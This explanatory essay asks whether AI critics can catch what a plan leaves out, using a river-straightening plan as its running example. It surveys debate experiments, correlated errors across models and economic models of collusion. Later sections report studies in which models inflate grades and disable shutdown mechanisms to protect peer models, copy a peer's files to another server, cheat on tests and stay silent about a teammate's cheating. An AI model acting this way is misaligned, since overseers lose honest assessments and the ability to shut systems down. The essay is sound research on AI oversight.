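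Among people who judged a claim alone after reading a debate about it, 41.3% had the right answer before the debate and 57.6% had it afterwards. In consultancy, where the judge could question a single AI system, the share with the right answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

Some of the gain from debate may have come from doubt alone. There were only two answers, so people who doubted their first choice and guessed again would have been right about half the time, up from 41%. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, but the more confident ones were right more often. Among these judges and those who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right straight after the debate, compared with 74% of the ones who were at least 75% sure.

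Combining several people's votes worked better than relying on one person. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve the results further. A council that has heard both sides of the river plan might therefore do well to vote before its members discuss it, with each member stating how confident they are.

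Results varied widely among the AI judges. Without instructions to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two other AI judges improved significantly when the researchers had instructed them to hold particular beliefs, so the study's title is too sweeping. The contrast with people may also be partly due to differences in starting accuracy. Every debate included an argument for the wrong side, and a judge that is already right 85% of the time has little to gain from a debate but can become much less accurate if that argument is persuasive.

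When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel and had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, while the opposite was true in panels of different models.

Truth may have little advantage with unsure listeners. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) ran experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people, and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive when the listener had low confidence. False claims were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. Most councillors hearing about flood peaks for the first time would be unsure, so a false alarm could persuade them as easily as a real one.

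### Mathematics, code and puzzles are not plans

None of these experiments asked a critic to review a plan. Elasky and colleagues mention long-horizon planning as an intended use, but say their results don't establish that critics would help with it. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks with no checkable answer. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on such tasks.

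A sufficiently able critic can find a mistake in the solution to a mathematics problem by reading carefully, because everything the critic needs is in the problem and the solution. The river plan doesn't mention the town, so a critic has to already know about the town or look for information outside the plan.

The answer to a mathematics problem is also either right or wrong, and the judge at Google DeepMind ruled only on the final answer. A plan can include an accurate account of the harm to the town and still be worth carrying out if the city builds storage basins or pays for the damage. Even with proof that flood peaks will rise by 40 centimetres, the council must still weigh the damage against the benefits, and a critic trained to argue that the plan should fail has no reason to help it do so.

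The lack of an answer key would also make judge hacking very hard to notice. Researchers could tell that their critics were bluffing because they knew which solutions were right. If a critic of river plans learned to win by inventing dangers, the record would look as though the critic had been diligent and the judge cautious. It might take a flood, or decades without one, to show whether the dangers were real.

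The programming tasks come closest to the problem of omissions, because a program can work in every case its author thought of and fail in one the author forgot, such as an empty list. The critic can name an input that breaks the program, and the judge can trace what happens line by line. Elasky and colleagues describe such counterexamples as one of the concrete reasons critics gave judges to disagree with the proposer. A critic of the river plan could similarly take a flood from the gauge records and follow it down the new channel, hour by hour, until it reaches the town. However, that critic would have to work out where to search, whereas a programming task states what inputs the program must handle.

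## When critic and proposer miss the same things

Opposed rewards give the critic a reason to name the downstream town, but they only affect how the parties use what they know. If neither party knows that a straight channel raises flood peaks, nobody at the hearing will mention it, however large the critic's fee is.

A higher fee could help by paying for an extra week of research, but people look for trouble where they expect it. A critic who learned about rivers from the same books as the proposer may spend that week on bridge foundations and the price of farmland. A *shared blind spot* is a side effect that the critic is likely to miss because the proposer missed it too.

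### What the overlap costs

Suppose the proposer and the critic each miss 20% of the side effects of river plans. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the side effects. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same ones, then

share that both miss = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share that each misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The proposer missed 20% in all, so the critic misses 12/20, or 60%, of what the proposer missed. A test on side effects in general would still show the critic finding 80% of them, but it finds only 40% of the ones the city hired it to find.

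This changes what the critic's silence is worth. In the earlier calculation, a critic with an 80% chance of knowing about a harm cut a 30% risk to 8% by raising no objection. If the risk is of a harm that the proposer missed, and the critic has only a 40% chance of knowing about it, the remaining risk is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

| Correlation | Side effects that both miss | Share of the proposer's misses that the critic also misses | Risk after the critic's silence |
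|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 30% |

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Several groups have measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a useful measure has to remove that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define

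similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over many multiple-choice questions. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For accuracies *a* and *b* and questions with *n* options, it is

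*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

Strictly, *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If two models are each right 80% of the time on ten-option questions, their chance agreement is about 64%. If they agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.3.

Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The researchers don't know the cause, and their data cover only multiple-choice questions.

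Better models could leave fewer side effects undiscovered even if the critic catches a smaller share of what the proposer misses. If an older proposer and critic each miss 20% of side effects, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, both miss 7.2%. If a newer proposer and critic each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The city is better off with the newer pair, although the newer critic catches only 45% of what its proposer misses, compared with 64% for the older critic.

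Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

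The correlation between the marks a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

### Does it matter who built the critic?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

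Sharing a developer raised the agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on HuggingFace, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and other characteristics. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, raised it by 7.6 points. On Helm, accuracy had the largest effect: if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was about 13.5 points higher. On HuggingFace, it was 5 points higher.

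Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A city that used one to criticise the other's plans might mistake the criticism for an independent opinion.

When Kim's team used one model's answers to grade another's, the judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever its own answer was the same. Similarly, a critic with no bias toward the proposer could pass a faulty river plan because it makes the same mistake.

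*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that when models judge which of two responses is better, their errors are about as correlated between companies as within the same company. Among leading commercial models on the RewardBench test, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

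The results from Kim's and Hossain's teams seem to conflict because the teams measured different things. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If they both miss only four of the same questions, as expected by chance, the correlation between their errors is zero. But if they chose the same wrong option on all four, Kim's measure is 100%. If they miss the same 20 questions but always choose different wrong options, the correlation is 1 and Kim's measure is zero.

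The tasks also differ, since Kim's multiple-choice questions offered several wrong answers and a choice between two responses has only one. The effect of sharing a developer in Kim's data was small enough that Hossain's team could have missed it with only three Gemini models in their comparison. The effect of a shared background may also depend on the test. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were slightly less correlated within a model family than between families on RewardBench, but more correlated within families on another test, UltraFeedback.

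Both teams found that accurate models from different companies often share errors. Hossain's measure is closer to the ρ in the river calculation, because a plan can leave out the town in only one way. If the correlation of 0.42 applied to side effects, and the proposer and critic each missed 20% of them, the critic would miss about 54% of those the proposer missed.

These findings may not apply to omissions from plans, because the studies measured wrong answers. Somebody had already written the questions, and the right answer was always available. A model might correctly answer "Does straightening a river raise flood peaks downstream?" and still not raise the subject when reviewing a plan. Models could overlap more or less in what they fail to raise than in what they get wrong.

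Listing possible side effects is more like a creative task. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim's team, found that different models' responses to such tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. This suggests critics would list similar side effects, but it doesn't show how often they would all leave out the same serious one.

### Another vendor's model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different company's model catches errors that the original model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. One of the five errors was always a piece of missing functionality, the type most like an omission from a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a fresh session of Opus 4.6 then reviewed the work.

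In the first round, the same-model reviewer found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (57%), while two reviews by the original model found 64 (43%). Both reviewers missed the other 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance. The weakest outside model scored no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

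For missing functionality, the same-model reviewer found 19% of the planted errors, and the outside models found 14%, 17% and 21%. The outside models did no better on average, though they may have caught different cases. Every outside model did better than the same-model reviewer on tutorials, but GPT-5.4 did worse than it on programs. A river plan is more like a tutorial than a program, so there is some reason to try an outside critic.

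Song worked alone and acknowledges several weaknesses in the data. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Some records of the original model's reviews can't be verified. That model's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 57% result comes from one of the most favourable pairings.

Using a different kind of model as the critic may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a *decision model* that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In 84 cases where Jev was confident but wrong according to human ratings, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, about 50% would have matched.

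Human raters had also disagreed with each other about many of these cases, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. The result for a second decision model was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. The overlap was no higher than expected on one of the seven sets of material.

A weaker critic may make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. If such a critic also missed 20% of side effects, it would miss about 26% of those the proposer missed, compared with 54% for a leading model. But a weaker critic will probably miss more overall. If it misses 40% of all side effects, it will miss about 47% of those the proposer missed, and most of the advantage disappears. Anyone choosing a critic should therefore test it on side effects the proposer has missed, because neither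 its accuracy nor its independence alone is enough to predict how many of them it will catch.

### More critics

Using several critics works poorly when they miss the same things. Suppose that for half of all side effects, the proposer and the critics either all notice the effect or all miss it. For the other half, each notices or misses the effect independently. The proposer and each critic still miss 20% of both kinds. This produces the correlation of 0.5 used above.

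However many critics the city hires, everyone then misses the same 20% of the first half, which is 10% of all side effects. One critic reduces the share that nobody finds from 20% to 12%. A second reduces it to 10.4%, and a third to just under 10.1%. If ten critics stay silent about a 30% risk, the risk is still about 18%, barely lower than the 20% after one critic's silence. If two critics' misses were unrelated to each other's and to the proposer's, their silence would have cut the risk to less than 2%.

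Software engineers have a similar problem when they write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on each result. This method, *N-version programming*, depends on the versions failing independently, or at least rarely failing together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether versions written by AI systems meet this condition.

Panels of AI judges provide some evidence on how quickly the benefit runs out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

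effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ],

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were already worth about two. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing one judge from each developer didn't help, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

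These figures are about voting, and critics work somewhat differently. In a vote, eight mistaken judges defeat the one who is right, but a critic who alone thinks of the town can still show the council the gauge readings. How often the whole panel failed is therefore more relevant to critics. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

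At least one judge was right on the other 949, so a larger panel did add something. But with only three possible answers, a judge who disagreed with the others might have been right by luck. Naming the town by luck is much harder. Each new critic will also raise its own false alarms, which the judge must have time to check.

A low average correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that a panel is safe either. Hossain and colleagues created a test in which a group of judges with the same weakness failed together. As they added more of these failures, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the panel looked more independent because the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the estimated number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

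### A human specialist

People learn from different experience than language models do, so a human critic might miss different things. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people doing the same kind of task were equivalent to four to six independent votes, while the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 to 2.5 across three datasets.

This comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli treated the answer that most of 100 human annotators gave as correct, so a typical human opinion was right by definition. Kohli also simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from the annotators' pooled answers, which would hide any habits that particular people shared. A separate limitation is that the annotators were not specialists reviewing plans. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would be more independent.

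None of these studies tested a specialist as a critic of an AI system's plan. A hydrologist would very likely know about flood peaks, but might not think of the effect on a ferry company's licence. Specialists can also be wrong, as Honsell was about the Rhine.

The city could improve its chances of finding side effects the proposer missed by choosing a specialist with different experience, such as an engineer who has managed floods on the lower river. As with an AI critic, the city should ask for the specialist's list of side effects before showing them the plan.

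### Different information or tools

Taking information away from a critic doesn't seem to make it notice different things. In Song's experiment, the same-model reviewer in a fresh session could see neither the original request nor the conversation that produced the work. It did not score significantly better than a review in the original session, and the errors found by these two reviews overlapped about as much as those found by two fresh reviews. A copy of the river plan's author that has no record of writing the plan still has the same idea of what a river plan should cover.

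Adding information is more promising, because a new fact can prompt a question that neither the critic nor the proposer would have thought of. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a version of this for panels of AI judges that approve false factual claims together. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, its procedure further checks the approved claim against evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

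This suits factual claims, because somebody can find a source for them. For a plan's future side effects, the city could instead give the critic a program that lists every settlement within 100 kilometres downstream, and tell it to estimate the change in flood peaks at each one. The critic would then check the town even if it would otherwise have missed the flood risk there.

Suppose the critic misses 60% of what the proposer missed, and the program and its estimates miss 30%. If the program's misses are unrelated to the critic's, both miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. When neither finds anything, a 30% risk of an omitted side effect falls to about 7%, compared with about 20% when only the critic has checked. The program's 30% miss rate is invented, and no study here tests such a tool on plans. The program would also find nothing outside the area and the kinds of harm that its designers chose, so if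 they had searched only upstream, it would still have missed the town.

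## When a critic knows and stays silent

An engineer who has managed floods on the lower river will probably see that a straight channel endangers the town. But if that engineer hopes to work for the firm that will dig the channel, they may not tell the city. A critic engages in *collusion* when it knows of an omission and stays silent or falsely approves the plan, even without an explicit agreement. Paying for more research won't solve this, because the critic already knows about the omission.

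### What silence is worth

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model in which a worker can pay a supervisor to stay silent. An employer hires both, and the supervisor tries to find out how easily the worker can meet a target. The search doesn't always produce proof. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it. If proof that the target is easy would lower the worker's pay, the worker can offer the supervisor part of the difference to report that the search found nothing. The employer can't tell that report from an honest report of a failed search.

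Tirole showed that the employer does at least as well with a contract that prevents such deals as with one that tolerates them. To prevent them, the contract must pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting as the worker would offer for silence.

In the river case, suppose the firm makes 10 million if the city approves the channel, and the critic has proof that the town's flood peaks will rise. The firm would pay up to 10 million for silence. A secret payment is worth less than its face value to the critic, who has to disguise it and might go to prison. If each million is worth only 0.6 million to the critic, the city needs

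reward for reporting ≥ 0.6 × 10 = 6 million.

A critic on a flat fee earns nothing extra by reporting a side effect. Only conscience or professional pride would lead them to refuse a bribe, so the bribe can be much smaller than one for a critic who is paid for reporting.

The city pays the six million only when the critic proves an omission. If that happens with 24% of plans, the average cost is 1.44 million per plan. If each of those channels would do 20 million more harm than good, stopping them saves an average of 4.8 million per plan. A city that doesn't count the town's losses may still think the payment isn't worth it.

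The city can also reduce how much the firm gains from approval. If the city pays 5 million for the design whatever happens, and approval is worth only another 5 million, the necessary reward falls to 3 million. Tirole's employer similarly weakens the worker's incentives, so the worker has less to hide.

Two features of real reviews make the problem harder than it is in the model. Flood forecasts are not proof in Tirole's sense, so a critic who would be paid 6 million for a frightening forecast has a strong reason to exaggerate. The payment for silence may also be legal income rather than a bribe. If a consultancy earns 0.8 million a year from firms that dig channels, and would lose that work for ten years by objecting, silence is worth 8 million to it, which is more than the reward.

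### Being paid not to look

A critic can be paid not to look for side effects, as well as to keep quiet about those it finds. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money in advance and stops monitoring. A river critic who made such a deal could later swear truthfully that it knew of no harm to the town.

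A reward that is just large enough to prevent silence may not prevent this. Suppose a flood study costs the critic 0.5 million and has a 24% chance of proving harm, and neither the critic nor the firm knows the result beforehand. With a reward of 6 million, the study earns the critic 0.24 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.94 million on average. The firm expects to lose 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 million if the study goes ahead, and a secret payment of that size is worth 1.44 million to the critic. The critic will therefore agree not to look. To prevent both kinds of deal, the reward has to be at least

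0.6 × 10 + 0.5 / 0.24 ≈ 8.1 million.

The second term is the cost of the study divided by its chance of proving something, so it is small when studies are cheap and usually informative. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the employer can ignore payments for not looking if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. But a study of a whole river is expensive and may not settle anything.

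### Rules that make silence pay

Debate has constant-sum rewards, so the two sides have no joint gain to share through these deals. But a sensible-looking change to the rules can bring that gain back.

Suppose the critic has a 50% chance of winning and notices a fatal flaw in the plan that is hard to explain. If the judge follows the explanation, the critic's chance of winning rises to 55%. But there is a 10% risk that the explanation confuses the judge and the debate ends without a result. The city could treat that as a draw, worth half a win to each side, or give both sides nothing in the hope that they will argue more clearly.

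| What happens | Critic's average reward | Proposer's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic doesn't mention the flaw | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Critic names it, confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.00 |
| Critic names it, confusion is a loss for both | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.90 |

The critic does better by naming the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but slightly better by staying silent if confusion counts as a loss for both sides. The stronger the critic's position, the more reason it has to avoid the risk of confusion. When confusion is a loss for both, silence is better if the critic's chance of winning without naming the flaw is above 45%. When confusion is a draw, that threshold rises to 95%.

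Giving both sides a bonus when the judge likes both plans could do the same damage. An advocate of city dikes might keep quiet to protect the bonus, even with a winning proof that the dikes harm the town less than the channel does. A good check on any new rule is to imagine two clever, greedy people playing under it and look for situations in which they would want the same thing.

Constant-sum rewards may still not produce real opponents when the parties are trained AI systems. Trainers choose the reward, but a system may come to want something that only accompanied the reward during training. For example, the proposer might have learned to seek a high score in the log, and the critic to seek the judge's thanks. In training, each got what it sought only by winning. At the council's hearing, the critic could praise the river plan and be thanked for it, while the proposer gets its high score.

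Two systems whose goals really are opposed can also cooperate if their beliefs differ. For example, a new flood study might settle a debate that each side currently has an even chance of winning. If the proposer and the critic each estimate that their own chance would fall to 30% once the study is done, both will prefer to go without it, and neither will request it.

A defender of debate can answer that the first problem arises for any AI system trained by reward, even one that works alone, so it needs a separate solution. On this view, opposed rewards are necessary but not sufficient. Differences in belief mostly disappear if one model plays both roles, as in Google DeepMind's debate training, although copies also share blind spots. This is a fair defense of debate in theory, but it doesn't help a city that has to rely on a trained critic before the separate solution exists.

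*The “AI Debate” Debate* includes a partial remedy for deals that involve the outside world. The human judge sits in a sealed room, and the debate ends when the judge leaves. The debaters then can't win by getting the judge to do something outside, because the result is already fixed. They could still trade praise for a high score inside the room.

### AI critics that spare the system they assess

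Some AI models are lenient with a system they are supposed to assess. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, placed models in a fictional company where doing an assigned job faithfully would lead to another AI model's shutdown. Each model learned from company files or a stored memory how well it had worked with the other model, but nobody told it to protect that model.

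*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the work, describes two scenarios that resemble the review of a plan. In the first, the critic writes a financial report on another system and grades that system from A to C. The accounts show steady losses, so the company's guidelines call for a C, which triggers a shutdown. In the second, the critic marks 20 of the system's answers against a benchmark, and the answers are bad enough to fail. The researchers subtracted a baseline rate from their results so that ordinary marking errors would not count as favouritism.

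*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) summarises how the models differed in their treatment of the other system. GPT 5.2 misrepresented the other system's work at a moderate rate, whether or not the two had got on well. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates of misconduct and made up technical reasons for raising scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, arguing that the other system deserved an appeal.

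*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly peer's shutdown mechanism 99.7% of the time and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files to another server in up to 97% of trials. These are the most striking percentages in press reports, but they don't measure how often a critic will inflate a grade.

For the judge, an open refusal is much better than an inflated grade. If a critic refuses to assess the river plan, the council knows it has no assessment and can hire somebody else. An inflated grade would lead the council to think the plan had passed.

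The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again. In a separate experiment, described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make shutdown decisions and also found models protecting a peer. The tendency isn't universal, since Yang sorted the models' behaviour into overriding the decision, refusing on principle and complying fully.

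### Whom the critic is sparing

One part of the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI system. The original researchers say they don't know why the models protect their peers. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes their suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AI systems. The result with the human employee fits the first explanation better.

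The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a critic spares only other models or people too. Dietrich, who is developing a system in which one model supervises several others, proposes removing the models' names from everything the supervisor reads. He hasn't tested this yet, and it may not achieve much if a critic would spare a person too. A city could instead avoid telling the critic what will happen to the proposer after a bad review. A critic that doesn't know an engineer's job is at stake has less reason to be lenient, though nobody has tested this on river plans either.

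According to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a blog post that draws on reporting by Axios, some critics suspect the experiments' set-up shaped the results because the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Potter replied that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Her reply answers part of the objection, because an inflated grade misleads the judge whatever the motive. It doesn't settle whether the same models would inflate grades more or less often in real work.

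Two facts count against dismissing the results as artificial. Google DeepMind had found that the self-protection in earlier reports depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, but Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file-copying scenarios in software that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the files, though that test didn't involve grading. Anthropic has since published case studies from tests of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the misconduct it examined included protecting another model.

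The larger doubt is whether the experiments apply to plan review, where the stakes are different. In the experiments, an honest grade gets somebody shut down or fired. An honest objection to a river plan usually means only that the proposer has to revise it, and a critic reluctant to do harm might raise the objection to protect the town's residents, if it considers them.

### Agents that nobody asked to criticise

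A critic told to look for faults may behave differently from a system that comes across one by accident. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested the second situation with 420 teams of AI agents. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers wrote.

Each of the three agents had to write a short program that would pass five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the instructions. For example, one task was to identify leap years, and the fifth test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test or by hard-coding the wrong answer for that case. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated, adding, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." The researchers checked whether the other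 agents mentioned the admission in their final reports to the user.

Half the teams were told that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 31.0% of agents reported the peer's cheating, compared with 29.0% in the other teams, a difference small enough to be chance. The warning may have had so little effect because the auditor was reading the chat and not the final reports.

The choice of model mattered far more.

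| Model | Read the peer's message | Cheated after the peer's admission | Reported the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 0% | 90–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 98% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 98% | 0–20% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 77% | 0–20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85% | 90% | 0–20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0–20% |

The first column also includes teams whose fourth agent said it had reported the faulty test honestly. The last column gives the range across teams with and without an auditor. The five models other than Claude share a single range.

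No agent in this experiment was assigned to criticise. The agents were told to work alone and not to discuss the task with each other, and nothing rewarded them for reporting a teammate, so an agent that wrote only about its own program had arguably done what it was asked. The low figures therefore don't show that these models would keep quiet as critics. Claude models had high figures, but they might still stay silent if objecting put them at a disadvantage.

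The table also doesn't show why the Claude models reported so much more. They may be more inclined to report, or they may have found it easier because they were the only models that never cheated. An agent that has just written in a wrong answer would draw attention to its own conduct by reporting a peer for doing the same, a risk that an honest agent doesn't face. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model that cheats about half the time, so that they could compare its honest runs with its dishonest ones. The same problem could arise with river plans, because a consultancy that never studies the lower river for its own clients will find it awkward to criticise a rival for leaving it out.

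Some agents that learned of the cheating copied it. DeepSeek's agents cheated 78% of the time when the fourth agent said nothing and 98% of the time when it admitted cheating, and some then described cheating as the team's normal practice. When the fourth agent instead said that it had left the test failing and explained why, they cheated 45% of the time. A proposer that openly reports its plan's downstream damage might encourage other proposers to do the same.

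### Telling silence from ignorance

In Ozer and colleagues' first trial run, the notice of a new chat message reached the Claude and GPT agents only after they had decided to hand in their work, and none of the 36 read it. If the researchers had only counted reports, the Claude models would have seemed to be covering for their teammate. Once the notice arrived earlier, most of them reported the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents still never opened the message, so they didn't report the cheating because they didn't know about it.

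In the full experiment, 332 of the 420 agents whose teammate admitted cheating had read the admission. Only 120 of the 420 were Claude agents, so at least 212 of those 332 ran on other models. Based on the percentages, about 18 agents on those other models reported the cheating, so nearly 200 read the admission and didn't report it.

A judge can't tell from silence alone whether a critic is unaware of a harm or knows about it and isn't saying so. A critic who has a 40% chance of knowing about a harm and always reports what they know will expose it as often as one who has an 80% chance of knowing but speaks up only half the time, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To expose the harm more often, the first critic needs to know more about rivers, while the second needs a better reason to speak.

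A log of what the critic opened is the easiest evidence to collect. In the replication of the peer-preservation work, the smallest model looked up its history with the other system only about 46% of the time, until the researchers added a one-sentence reminder that raised the figure to 99%. Before the reminder, about half its runs couldn't be used to measure loyalty to a friendly peer, because the model hadn't seen that history. If the river critic never opened the gauge records, it probably didn't know what they contained. If it did open them, it had the figures but may not have understood what they meant for the town.

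The city could also ask the critic directly whether a straight channel raises flood peaks downstream. If the critic has no reason to hide the truth, a wrong answer is good evidence of ignorance. A right answer is only weak evidence that the critic stayed silent on purpose, because a critic can know the fact without thinking of it during a review.

Changing the stakes while keeping the information the same is more revealing. Researchers could give an AI critic the same river plan many times, telling it in half the runs that a bad review will shut the proposer down. Suppose it names the town in 70% of the runs with nothing at stake and in 30% of the others. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the critic has the same knowledge in both. It must be holding back in about

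(70 − 30) / 70 ≈ 57%

of the cases in which it would otherwise have spoken. With 50 runs of each kind, the margin of error on the 40-point difference is about 18 points, so a test of this size would miss a mild tendency to hold back. It would also miss a critic that holds back equally in both conditions. The 30% of runs in which the critic doesn't name the town even with nothing at stake could be either ignorance or silence.

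Dietrich suggests a similar comparison, in which a system gets the same inputs with and without a sign that someone is monitoring it. If the river critic names the town only when it thinks the council is watching, it also knew about the danger when it stayed silent.

An AI critic's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Potter's team let models write notes and told them that nobody would monitor these. In its notes, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, while Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that marking wrong answers as right would lift its peer above the shutdown threshold. In the replication, another model classified Kimi K2.5's reasoning in runs where Kimi moved a peer's files against instructions. It found that Kimi recognised the conflict and gave a justification in 99% of these runs. The runs involved moving files, not grading, so they don't show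 how often a critic knows that a grade is false.

Notes that mention the town and then give a reason for leaving it out are strong evidence of collusion. Notes that never mention the town are weaker evidence that the critic didn't know about it, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Asking a model for its private plans may also change what it does. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) questions whether the premeditated deception in earlier tests came from the models or from the way researchers tested them. In the paper's own simulation, no prompt mentioned deception or strategy, yet 28.65% of messages were deceptive even among agents with aligned goals. A critic may therefore deceive without writing a plan to do so in its notes.

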